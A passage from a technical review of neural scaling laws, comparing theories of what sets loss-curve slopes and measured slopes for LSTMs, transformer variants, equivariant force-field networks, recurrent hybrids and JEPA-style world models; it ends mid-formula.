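Michaud and colleagues tested this theory on 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Each puzzle asked whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly at about the predicted rate. In Pythia, a family of open LLMs of different sizes, however, the loss on most tokens improves at several scales instead of dropping once. They suggest that most tokens depend on many skills, which would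 explain the repeated improvements but also makes the theory harder to test.

On either account, a new architecture trained on the same text should keep roughly the same slope, because the dimension and the skill frequencies come mostly from the text. It could still have a lower coefficient, for instance by fitting each skill into fewer parameters. On Sharma and Kaplan's account, the architecture could also change the slope, because the network helps determine which features of the data it uses. An architecture that found a lower-dimensional description of the same text would have a steeper slope.

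New data could change the slope more directly. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) found in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* that switching image datasets or adding noise to the images had a strong effect on the slope, while merging the categories a classifier had to tell apart did not. New data could make the slope either steeper or shallower. Data with more kinds of relevant variation would have a higher dimension and produce a shallower slope, but a successor's developers might well want such data because there is more to learn from it.

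Under the manifold account, progress could also slow for a reason unrelated to the floor. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that a data manifold might be shaped like a pancake, with some directions so thin that only very large networks can resolve them. Once a network began to resolve those directions, d would rise and the slope would become shallower. The same would probably happen to another architecture trained on the same text.

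### Softmax, width and depth

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the slope of the loss curve for today's LLMs hardly depends on the details of the data. They attribute the slope to three mechanisms that limit training, the network's width and its depth. Each mechanism comes from an earlier paper by their group.

The training limit comes from the last step of prediction. An LLM gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. In most contexts only a few next tokens are likely, and softmax needs large differences between scores to concentrate the probability on them. Let z be the typical size of the scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, show that once z is fairly large, but still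 well below its ideal value, the reducible loss is proportional to 1/z. (Roughly, the remaining errors come from near-ties between the top tokens, and increasing the scores leaves fewer near-ties.) The gradient, which determines how strongly training pushes z upwards, is the derivative of the loss and so is proportional to 1/z². With t for training time:

dz/dt ∝ 1/z², so z ∝ t^(1/3) and reducible loss ∝ t^(−1/3)

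The training signal therefore weakens as the network improves. The only property of the text this calculation uses is that its next-token probabilities are peaked. Here t is the number of training steps, each weighted by the size of its update. LLMs usually train on each piece of text about once, so t is roughly proportional to the number of tokens D, and β is 1/3.

Width, the number of values a network uses to represent each token, limits the network in a different way. A network has to represent far more words and concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. When many directions share w dimensions as evenly as possible, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/w. These overlaps cause errors. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that the loss in a toy model falls as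 1/w for a wide range of concept frequencies. In four families of open LLMs, they measured a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's exponent of 1. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that this match supports an interpretation of the output layer but doesn't identify what causes the loss to fall in the rest of the network.

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that the middle layers of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model made similar small adjustments to 99.6% of tokens, and that in deeper models each layer adjusted them less. They found little sign that most layers build on one another, with early ones handling grammar and later ones handling meaning. Instead, the layers seem to act like many rough estimates being averaged. If the layers' errors are independent, this averaging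 reduces the squared error as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the model's depth, or number of layers.

Liu and Gore add the three limits to the floor:

L = E + c₁/t^(1/3) + c₂/w + c₃/ℓ

A transformer has about 12w²ℓ parameters. For a given N, the best shape keeps width and depth in a fixed proportion, so both grow as N^(1/3), and their two loss terms merge into one proportional to N^(−1/3). Both α and β are then 1/3, so the compute slope, αβ/(α + β), is (1/9)/(2/3) = 1/6.

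To check this, Liu and Gore fitted three sets of training runs. They mostly fixed the exponents at the theoretical values, but they also let them vary:

| Models | Quantity scaled | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla runs | Tokens | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla runs | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla runs | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
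| Farseer | Tokens | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The agreement is good but not perfect. The Chinchilla width exponent is about two standard errors too low, and Farseer's parameter exponent is about three too low. Liu and Gore also excluded undertrained runs, including 80 of the 404 Farseer runs, because they say the formula applies only to well-trained models. The Chinchilla runs they used for the compute slope stay below 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of a frontier run of 10^26. The bigger problem is that all three sets consist of transformers trained on text, so they can support a slope of 1/6 for such models but can't show that other data would give the same slope.

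If the theory is right, most new architectures will only lower the coefficient. Liu and Gore expect this of looped transformers and of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as long as the three mechanisms still operate. A lower coefficient can still save a lot of compute. At a slope of 1/6, cutting the coefficient by 10% lowers loss as much as using 1.9 times the compute.

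Changing the slope would require removing one of the mechanisms. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest architectures whose layers build on one another. In their toy model, layers that followed a smooth path instead of averaging independent errors could also reduce the depth error as 1/ℓ³. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest better optimisers, or predicting a token in stages so that softmax never has to cover the whole vocabulary at once. The compute formula gives an idea of how much each change could achieve:

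| Change | Compute slope | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | 64 times |
| Depth error falls as 1/ℓ³ | 3/16 | 40 times |
| Depth error disappears | 1/5 | 32 times |
| Training-time error disappears | 1/3 | 8 times |

Even perfect use of depth would help only moderately, because width and training time would still limit the network. Removing the training limit would help much more, but a successor without softmax might face a different limit. Liu and Gore note that the statistics of language predict a data slope of 0.14 to 0.19, which matches the early part of LLM training, before the predicted probabilities become peaked. If a successor stayed in that regime, with a data slope of 0.19 and a parameter slope of 1/3, halving the reducible loss would take about 300 times the compute.

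Liu and Gore think that training steps limit pretraining more than the supply of new text does. If they are right, a network could keep improving by reusing text, as long as the text was good and varied enough. A successor that needed no human text would then have less of an advantage over LLMs.

### The order in which a network learns

*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) considers a task made up of infinitely many skills, where lacking the jth most valuable skill adds j^(−1.6) to the loss. It uses this example to show that networks learning the same task can have different slopes, depending on the order in which they learn the skills.

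Let N be the number of things a network has room to learn, some of them useless for the task. A network that learns strictly in order of value acquires the N most valuable skills. The total loss from the skills it lacks is about N^(−0.6)/0.6, so loss falls with a slope of 0.6 on a log-log plot.

A network that wastes most of its capacity on useless details might learn only the first N^(1/4) skills. The same sum then starts much earlier, and the loss is proportional to (N^(1/4))^(−0.6), or N^(−0.15). Multiplying N by 10,000 cuts this network's loss by a factor of only 4, compared with about 250 for the orderly one.

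A single missing skill can also change the slope. A network with room for N skills might learn almost everything in order but always lack the skill just after the first N^(1/4). With room for 10,000 skills it lacks the 11th, and with room for 100 million it has learned the 11th but lacks the 101st. Lacking that one skill adds about (N^(1/4))^(−1.6), or N^(−0.4), to the loss, which eventually exceeds the loss from all the skills beyond the first N combined.

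| What the network learns | Loss when N = 10,000 | Loss when N = 100 million | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills in order of value | 0.0066 | 0.000026 | 0.60 |
| All but one valuable skill | 0.028 | 0.00065 | 0.40 |
| Mostly useless details | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Every row has the same task and the same floor, since each network would eventually learn every skill. Michaud and colleagues get a slope that depends only on the data because they assume every network learns skills in order of frequency. Wang drops that assumption. Wang's preprint comes from a law school, and the experiments it proposes haven't been run yet, but the example is easy to check by hand.

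The experimental support comes from other groups, whose results Wang summarises. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025) studied feature learning, in which a network changes its internal representation during training instead of only reweighting the features it started with. Feature learning made loss fall more steeply with training time and compute on tasks that the initial features suited badly, but made little difference on tasks that those features already suited.

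Cagnetta and colleagues (2025) compared architectures on artificial languages with a hierarchical structure, in which small units combine into larger ones. Convolutional networks have a similar structure, because they apply the same operation to each small neighbourhood and pass the results upwards. Wang reports that they scaled faster than transformers. This is evidence that architecture can affect the slope, though the languages happen to suit convolutional networks. The result is also compatible with Liu and Gore's theory, because a convolutional network can use its layers to build up a hierarchy, which Liu and Gore think most transformer layers do not do.

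If this account is correct, the slope of a successor's scaling curve would depend on the task. An architecture built around how objects move might have a steeper slope than a transformer on video and a shallower one on text. A successor's designers would need to know which structure in the task LLMs learn late or inefficiently, and build a network that learns it sooner.

### Telling the theories apart

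| What sets the slope | New architecture, same text | Same architecture, new data |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Slope stays about the same | Slope changes with the data's dimension or skill frequencies |
| Generic mechanisms | Slope stays at 1/6 unless the design removes a mechanism | Slope stays at 1/6 if the right predictions are still peaked |
| The match between network and task | Slope may change in either direction | Slope may change, and differently for each architecture |

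The safest expectation for a new architecture trained on the same text is a lower coefficient with the same slope. The matching account is the only one in which changing the network would ordinarily change the slope, and the change could be for the worse. Alexander's prediction that a successor would improve at the same rate is therefore reasonable for a successor trained on the same text, if "rate" means slope. It has much less support for one that learns from new data.

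Existing fits provide one test. Michaud and colleagues' formula predicts β from α. The corrected Chinchilla fit has an α of 0.35, so β should be about 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. For Farseer, the formula predicts 0.23, but the fitted value is 0.35. Liu and Gore's prediction of 1/3 for both slopes is closer in each case. But this doesn't rule out the data as the cause. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) acknowledges that Michaud and colleagues' model usually underestimates the slope in training steps, and offers a variant that keeps the same skill frequencies but changes the rule for how long each skill takes to learn. This variant predicts equal slopes for parameters and steps.

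A more direct test would be to train one transformer design on texts with different statistics. The slope should change if the data determine it, and stay near 1/6 if the generic mechanisms do. In experiments with images, Bahri and colleagues found evidence that the data determine the slope, but they trained classifiers on fixed datasets, and the one-third law applies to networks that keep seeing new examples.

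Both could be right under different conditions. In Liu, Liu and Gore's toy model, the amount of superposition depends on weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small. With strong superposition, the loss falls as 1/w for most frequency distributions. With weak superposition, the network ignores rare concepts, and the frequencies of those concepts set the slope, much as Michaud and colleagues predict. Researchers could try to produce the same switch between strong and weak superposition in a small language model.

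Testing the matching account requires at least two architectures and two tasks. Wang proposes measuring what each network has learned at small scales, using that to predict which will have the steeper slope on each task, and only then training larger versions. The most informative result would be a reversal, where one architecture has the steeper slope on the first task and the other has it on the second. This would rule out the explanation that slope depends only on the data, which predicts the same slope for both architectures on a given task, and the explanation that slope is universal, which predicts the same slope everywhere.

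## Measured slopes of rival architectures on the same data

For years the usual finding was that a better architecture lowers the loss curve without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues reported this in 2017, and Bansal and colleagues reported much the same for machine translation in 2022. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) call this the conventional wisdom but argue against it. Around the same time as Bansal, Tay and colleagues compared architectures at several sizes and found that the ranking changed with scale. Two curves with the same slope and floor never cross, so a change in ranking suggests that some of the slopes differ.

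More recent experiments measure the slopes directly. Only slopes from the same study are worth comparing, because the text, the tokenizer and the range of compute all affect the result. For an ordinary transformer, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a compute slope of 0.093, Chen and colleagues found 0.111, and Hoffmann and colleagues had found 0.155. That spread is wider than most of the differences between architectures. (The two lower values are roughly what Liu and Gore's theory implies for the early part of training, so frontier models may have steeper slopes than these small experiments suggest.)

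### From LSTMs to transformers

Transformers replaced LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) in language modelling in the years after 2017. This is the field's most recent completed change of architecture, and the closest precedent for a successor that learns from the same text. An LSTM keeps only a fixed-size summary of the text it has read, while a transformer can directly access every earlier token in its window.

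Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain that estimate, Gundlach and colleagues removed known improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. For most improvements, it needed less than twice as much. All the improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts models, tokenizers and better data bring the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

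A difference in slope could explain much of that, because an advantage measured in small runs would then be larger in the large runs of 2023. To test this, the researchers trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, with the same tokenizer, and tuned the learning rate separately for each family. They also trained an older style of transformer, with four components changed back to their 2017 versions.

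| Network | Compute slope | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| Transformer, current style | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the current transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The fitted curves imply a gap of about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. By contrast, six years of changes to the transformer since 2017 hardly affected the slope of its curve.

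Other groups support the direction of this result. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers improve faster than LSTMs as parameters increase, because they make better use of long contexts. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found a steeper slope for transformers in speech modelling. Ho and colleagues credited the switch to transformers with a 60-fold gain, and Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 FLOP.

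The size of the gap is much less certain. By the C ≈ 6ND rule, the largest transformer run used only about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. With the floor of 1.9 included, the two loss thresholds are 5.3 and 4.4, so these models gave the correct token a typical probability of about 0.5% and 1.2%. Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves from these very poor language models to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 65,000 times that of the largest run, where they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction would move that estimate to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even with the curves fixed to match the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP.

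The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. The model had only one layer, but a two-layer version did worse at every size and had a shallower slope. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have done little comparable work on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The LSTM's training also passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have limited what it could learn from the 128-token passages. However, such short passages give a transformer little chance to use its advantage on long contexts.

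If the extrapolation is roughly right, the switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352 by 2023. Another factor of 3.7 comes from dividing compute between parameters and text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, instead of following the earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues. Following the earlier advice wasted a larger share of compute as training runs grew, so correcting it produced a growing advantage even though the slope of the best achievable curve stayed the same. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Toby Ord's view that algorithmic progress has only lowered the constant therefore fits the years since 2017 quite well, but the transformer seems to have been an exception.

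This also affects how much progress to expect from better algorithms alone. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year over LSTMs but stays at a factor of two over ordinary transformers. The advantage over LSTMs grows without any new inventions, because the transformers have a steeper scaling curve and larger training runs widen the gap. If compute stopped growing, that part of algorithmic progress would stop too.

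### Networks that grow during training

The best evidence of a steeper slope in a current language model comes from Chen and colleagues at New York University and the company Q Labs. In a standard transformer, each token passes through the same number of layers throughout training. They instead divide the layers into an opening section, a core and a closing section, and begin training with each token passing through the core twice. About 70% of the way through training, their best version copies the core so that each token makes four passes, and the copies then train separately.

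Their explanation is that networks learn simple patterns first and don't need much depth until later. A network that starts at full depth spends compute on layers it can't yet use well, and they suspect that deeper networks waste a larger share of their compute this way. If so, the saving from adding layers late should increase with scale.

They also add a "boundary operator" between sections, which rescales the network's internal state and adds back the output of the opening section. Without it, the internal state grows as a token moves through the layers, so each later layer changes it by a smaller proportion and some layers contribute very little. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues found a similar problem in Pythia and proposed a similar kind of remedy to steepen the slope.

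Each network got its own tuning and its own ratio of text to parameters. The compute multipliers, measured against a well-tuned standard transformer on a web dataset called FineWeb, were as follows:

| Change to the standard transformer | At 10^18 FLOP | At 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More layers for the same width | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator and two core passes | 1.19 | 1.34 |
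| The same, growing to four core passes | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The first change lowers the coefficient, since its advantage stays constant. The advantages of the others grow with compute, which implies a steeper slope. The full design raises the fitted slope from 0.1113 to 0.1168, about 5%, and from 0.1095 to 0.1146 on a second dataset, FineWeb-Edu.

A difference this small could easily come from the fitting method. Chen and colleagues estimated the floor from the standard transformer and used it for every network. If their estimate was too high, a curve that was lower but no steeper would have looked steeper. The multipliers don't have this problem, because they compare the compute two networks need to reach the same measured loss. They rise within the measured range, which is better evidence of a change in slope than the fitted slopes are.

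The researchers used their fit to predict the loss of a 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about eight times the largest budget in the fit. Its actual loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. Their curves for FineWeb-Edu give multipliers of 1.6 at 10^20 FLOP, 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and a projected 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP. The 1.8 figure compares the new design with an extrapolated curve for the standard transformer, so it is less certain than the multipliers in the table.

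The multiplier grows slowly, reaching 2.7 over five orders of magnitude, because the two slopes are close. If the old slope is γ₁ and the new one is γ₂, the multiplier grows with the old method's compute as C^(1 − γ₁/γ₂). With slopes of 0.1095 and 0.1146, the exponent is 0.045, so ten times as much compute makes the multiplier only about 11% larger. At 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Epoch AI judged the largest feasible run by 2030, the multiplier would be only about 4. The exponent for the move from LSTMs to transformers is 0.28, so ten times as much compute makes the multiplier 90% larger.

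The design is still useful, because a 2.7-fold saving on a frontier training run is worth a great deal of money, and the gain holds for training time as well as FLOP. But by the estimate Ord cites, better algorithms already cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, so at 10^25 FLOP this change of slope would equal roughly one year of ordinary progress. A successor that improved on LLMs in the same way would not look like a new era of scaling.

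Chen and colleagues also point out that their 7.4-billion-parameter model matches a version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about 20 times less compute. Most of that reduction can't come from the new architecture, since its advantage over a modern standard transformer is a factor of 1.8 at that budget. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and its developers trained it on different data. Chen and colleagues call the comparison indicative.

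### Looped and mixture-of-experts models

Liu and Gore expected looped transformers and mixture-of-experts models to lower the coefficient without changing the slope. For looping, experiments mostly support this. Chen and colleagues found that a network reusing the same parameters for each pass through its core needed 6% to 16% more compute than one with separate parameters for each pass, and this penalty did not grow with scale. They also cite Schwethelm and colleagues, who found that more looping gave strictly worse results when they fixed the number of layer passes and tuned model size and data together. However, SMELT's developers report that their model, which combines looping with mixture-of-experts, has efficiency gains that grow with scale. Their data and architecture are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily find out why.

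Sources disagree on whether the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary transformers grows with the training budget. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant factor of two, based on other people's estimates. Chen and colleagues cite a scaling law by Krajewski and colleagues in which it grows. Either way, frontier developers have used such models for years, so much of the benefit is already part of the LLM curve.

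Looping looks more promising when text is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 100 million tokens, repeating the text ten times. A network trained repeatedly on the same text begins to memorise it, and larger networks do so sooner. Adding loops made the network effectively deeper without adding parameters for memorising the text. The best number of passes through the loop rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest, and looped networks used 2.2 times less compute to match the best loss of larger, carefully tuned networks.

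This could help an architecture learn more from the world's limited stock of human text, although the experiment used only about one three-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate of that stock. Nobody has yet shown that the advantage holds at the scale of frontier models.

### Built-in symmetry

The largest measured differences in slope come from outside language. A neural force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom, which chemists otherwise calculate with slow quantum-mechanical methods. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. An equivariant network has this rule built in, while an ordinary network has to learn it from examples.

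Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules:

| Network | How it represents geometry | Compute slope | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | Raw positions, no built-in symmetry | 0.142 | about 130 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | about 55 times |
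| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | about 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric features that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | about 6 times |

These differences are far larger than any Chen and colleagues found. They also appear when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measure compute in GPU hours, which matters because equivariant networks often use hardware less efficiently.

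Another way to teach a network about symmetry is data augmentation, which means training it on rotated copies of the same examples. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave the unconstrained network five rotated copies of each molecule along with the original. Training took six times as much compute, and the compute slope didn't change.

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reached a different result on another physical task, predicting how rigid objects move as they fall and collide. It compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one at compute budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP. The equivariant transformer did better at every budget by a similar factor, which suggests a lower coefficient with about the same slope. With a limited number of distinct training examples, the equivariant transformer learned more from each one, but data augmentation let the standard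 transformer catch up if it trained for long enough.

The two studies largely agree about augmentation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tested scarce data by training on 1% of their molecules, repeated 100 times. The unconstrained network overfitted, but augmentation restored the slope it had with plentiful data. So augmentation can make up for missing data, but it didn't give the unconstrained network the steeper slope of an equivariant one.

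The two studies disagree about compute, and their choice of ordinary network may explain some of the disagreement. Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers made as similar as possible apart from the symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found ordinary transformers unstable on their task, so they used a message-passing network, in which atoms exchange information with their neighbours. That network got worse as they made it deeper, so it may have been a weak baseline. The four networks Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared also differ in more than symmetry, for example in how many atoms they process together.

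A weak baseline can't fully explain the difference in slopes. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh varied only the level of geometric detail inside eSEN, more detail still gave a steeper slope. A simpler dataset probably doesn't explain the effect either. Describing the positions of n atoms takes about 3n numbers, and accounting for rotation removes only three of them, so if slope depended only on the data's dimension, the change would be much smaller. The result fits better with the idea that slope depends on how well a network matches its task.

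Text has no comparable exact symmetry that designers know how to build in, so a slope of 0.403 is weak evidence of what a new language architecture could achieve. The result may be more relevant to a successor that learns from video or robots, because the physical world does have such symmetries.

### Recurrent networks for text

Some newer recurrent networks may scale better than the old LSTM. They keep a fixed-size memory, which means long texts take much less computation to process, but change how the network writes to that memory. These designs include state-space models and the xLSTM, a redesign by a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors. In 2025 the group reported that the xLSTM compared favourably with transformers across models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and that its advantage widened as texts got longer. The group was evaluating its own design,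 but its results cover much larger models than the LSTM comparison above.

Some commercial LLMs now combine recurrent layers with attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two mixed designs from scratch on the same text. The first, taken from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, has three recurrent layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet for every layer of full attention. The second, from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3, replaces the recurrent layers with attention that covers only nearby tokens. The researchers fitted scaling laws to runs between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, then tested the predictions by training two larger models of each design. All the predictions were within 0.5% of the measured loss.

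| Design | Training compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 2.629 |
| OLMo 3 | 3.0 × 10^20 | 2.613 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.4 × 10^20 | 2.542 |
| OLMo 3 | 9.8 × 10^20 | 2.489 |

Interpolating between these runs gives the Qwen3.5 design a compute multiplier of about 1.3 over the OLMo 3 design. Four runs so close together in compute can't show whether that advantage grows with scale. The recurrent layers may not be the only cause, because the two designs could differ in other ways. But the comparison suggests recurrence is no longer a handicap at this scale, at least in a network that keeps some full attention. Adding recurrent layers is a gradual change to LLMs, and developers have already adopted it without waiting for LLMs to stall.

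### Diffusion and energy-based models

Diffusion language models have much the same slopes as ordinary LLMs, but *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* estimates that they need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text. Because the amount of text needed grows only with the square root of compute, a diffusion model would exhaust the stock of human text with 5 to 45 times less compute than an ordinary LLM, at between 7 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^28. Unless diffusion models benefit more from repeated text, they would be a poor choice of successor if LLMs stalled because text had run out.

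An energy-based transformer scores how well a candidate prediction fits the text so far, then improves the candidate step by step to get a better score, rather than producing a prediction in one go. In 2025 its developers reported that its scaling rate was up to 35% higher than a standard transformer's on several measures, including compute. That would be close to the 39% difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes. But they tested only small models, and the method starts out needing more compute because each prediction takes several rounds of improvement. The claim therefore needs testing at much larger scale.

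### LeCun's text objective

Yann LeCun has argued for years that predicting the next token is the wrong way to build intelligent machines. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains a network to predict an internal representation of missing information instead of the raw information. Most JEPA work concerns images and video, but *Semantic Tube Prediction* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) applies a version of JEPA to text.

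As an LLM reads a sentence, its internal state changes with each token and traces a path through a space with many dimensions. Huang and colleagues suggest that, in a model without errors, short stretches of this path should be nearly straight, and that sideways movements are mostly noise. During training they pick three tokens at random positions s < r < t, with internal states h_s, h_r and h_t, and add this penalty to the usual loss:

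1 − cos(h_t − h_r, h_r − h_s)

The penalty is zero when the path from s to r points in the same direction as the path from r to t, and it increases as the path bends. The penalty adds almost no compute because the network already calculates these states.

In the main result, a model trained with the penalty on a sixteenth of the data matched the accuracy of ordinary training. Huang and colleagues say this directly violates the data term, b/D^β, in the loss formula of Chinchilla-style scaling laws.

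The experiment doesn't support such a strong statement. The 16-fold saving comes from one dataset, NL-RX-SYNTH, which pairs descriptions in English with regular expressions (short codes that specify patterns in text). The comparison is with standard fine-tuning, in which developers take an LLM that has already learned from a huge amount of text and train it further on a narrow task. The Chinchilla formula describes something else, namely how loss on general text falls when a model learns from scratch. A method could reduce the number of examples needed to teach an existing LLM one task without changing that formula at all. (The abstract that Huang and colleagues published for the ICLR 2026 conference gives the 16-fold figure without naming the dataset, which makes the result look more general than it is.)

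Researchers also can't tell from a saving at one level of accuracy whether the penalty changed the slope, the coefficient or both. They would have to pretrain models with and without the penalty on several amounts of text and compare the curves. That seems worth doing, because a 16-fold saving on pretraining text would greatly ease the shortage of human writing. The method would still improve LLMs rather than replace them, since it adds the penalty to the usual next-token prediction loss.

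### The cost of a fair comparison

A new architecture usually needs different training settings, and the wrong ones can change the apparent slope. When Chen and colleagues trained the boundary-operator network with the standard transformer's settings, its steeper slope disappeared and only a constant advantage remained. Poor settings can also favour the new design. When the team stopped adjusting the settings as the networks grew, this hurt the standard transformer most, which made the rivals' advantages look larger than they were.

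Tuning a rival properly takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues spent about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP searching for good settings for their one-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, roughly ten times the compute needed to train it once with the settings they chose. They want *ArchSpace* to become a public platform where researchers test new architectures against shared baselines. The simplest of its three tests saves compute by reusing the baseline's settings. This is sensible for a small modification, but given Chen's result, it could hide the kind of change in slope that would matter most for a successor.

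Wang and colleagues also explain why so few slopes have been independently checked. Academic researchers often lack the compute to test an architecture at more than one small scale, and companies rarely publish the designs they tried and abandoned. The big laboratories may have many proposals on hand, as Alexander says, but if they judged them in small experiments, they may have discarded some that start out worse than a transformer and overtake it at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues raise the same possibility, and note that limits on compute would make such architectures harder to discover and use.

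| Comparison | Scale tested | Slope or coefficient? | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | Up to about 2 × 10^17 FLOP | Slope, from 0.067 to 0.093 | Partial: other groups found the same direction, but the size is uncertain |
| Changes to the transformer since 2017 (Gundlach and colleagues) | Up to about 2 × 10^17 FLOP | Almost entirely coefficient | Consistent with older studies |
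| Growth during training (Chen and colleagues) | Fitted to 10^20 FLOP, with one run at 1.2 × 10^21 | Slope, by about 5% | None known; the same group repeated it on a second dataset |
| Symmetry in force fields (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh) | Up to 34 million molecules | Slope, from 0.142 to 0.403 | None known |
| Symmetry in colliding objects (Brehmer and colleagues) | 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP | Mostly coefficient | None known |
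| Recurrent layers or local attention (Wang and colleagues) | Up to about 10^21 FLOP | Lower curve with recurrent layers; slope unclear | None known |
| Straighter internal paths (Huang and colleagues) | Fine-tuning on one narrow dataset | Neither, for pretraining | None known |

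## Scaling in world models and robot learning

A successor to LLMs that learned from video or robot data would avoid the shortage of human text, but its loss couldn't be compared directly with an LLM's. Researchers can still test whether such systems improve predictably with scale, and whether a lower loss makes them more capable.

A world model predicts what will happen next, given a state of the world and an action. For example, given a camera image of a cup and a command that moves a robot's arm ten centimetres to the left, it predicts what the scene will look like afterwards. A robot can use such predictions to compare actions before it moves. Many people also use the term for models that continue a video without taking any action into account, and *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) notes that the boundaries of the category are still contested.

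Generative world models predict the future as images. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, generates a scene frame by frame, and each frame depends on what the user has just done. LeCun's alternative, the JEPA, predicts a summary of the future, which can leave out details that are unimportant or impossible to predict. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) gives the example of a field of grass. A model that generates images has to place every blade, while a JEPA can focus on the path of a moving object.

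### How a JEPA learns

V-JEPA 2 is Meta's JEPA for video. During training, it divides a clip into small blocks and hides some of them. An encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are its summary of what it sees. A second network, the target encoder, sees the whole clip and produces embeddings for the hidden blocks too. A predictor then receives the first encoder's embeddings and the positions of the hidden blocks, and tries to predict the target encoder's embeddings for those blocks:

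loss = |P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)|

Here x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip and Δ marks the hidden positions. E is the encoder, Ē the target encoder and P the predictor. The loss adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual numbers.

If both encoders gave every clip the same embedding, the predictor would always be right and this loss would fall to zero, but the embeddings would contain no information. V-JEPA 2 avoids this failure, called collapse, with a stop-gradient, which means the loss is never used to adjust the target encoder directly. Instead, the target encoder's parameters are a slowly moving average of the main encoder's. This works in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that researchers have only a limited theoretical understanding of why.

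LeWorldModel is a much smaller JEPA, with about 15 million parameters, and it has no target encoder. A single encoder turns each video frame into an embedding z. The predictor takes the current embedding and an action, and predicts the next embedding, ẑ. The loss has two terms:

loss = (ẑ − z)² + λ · SIGReg

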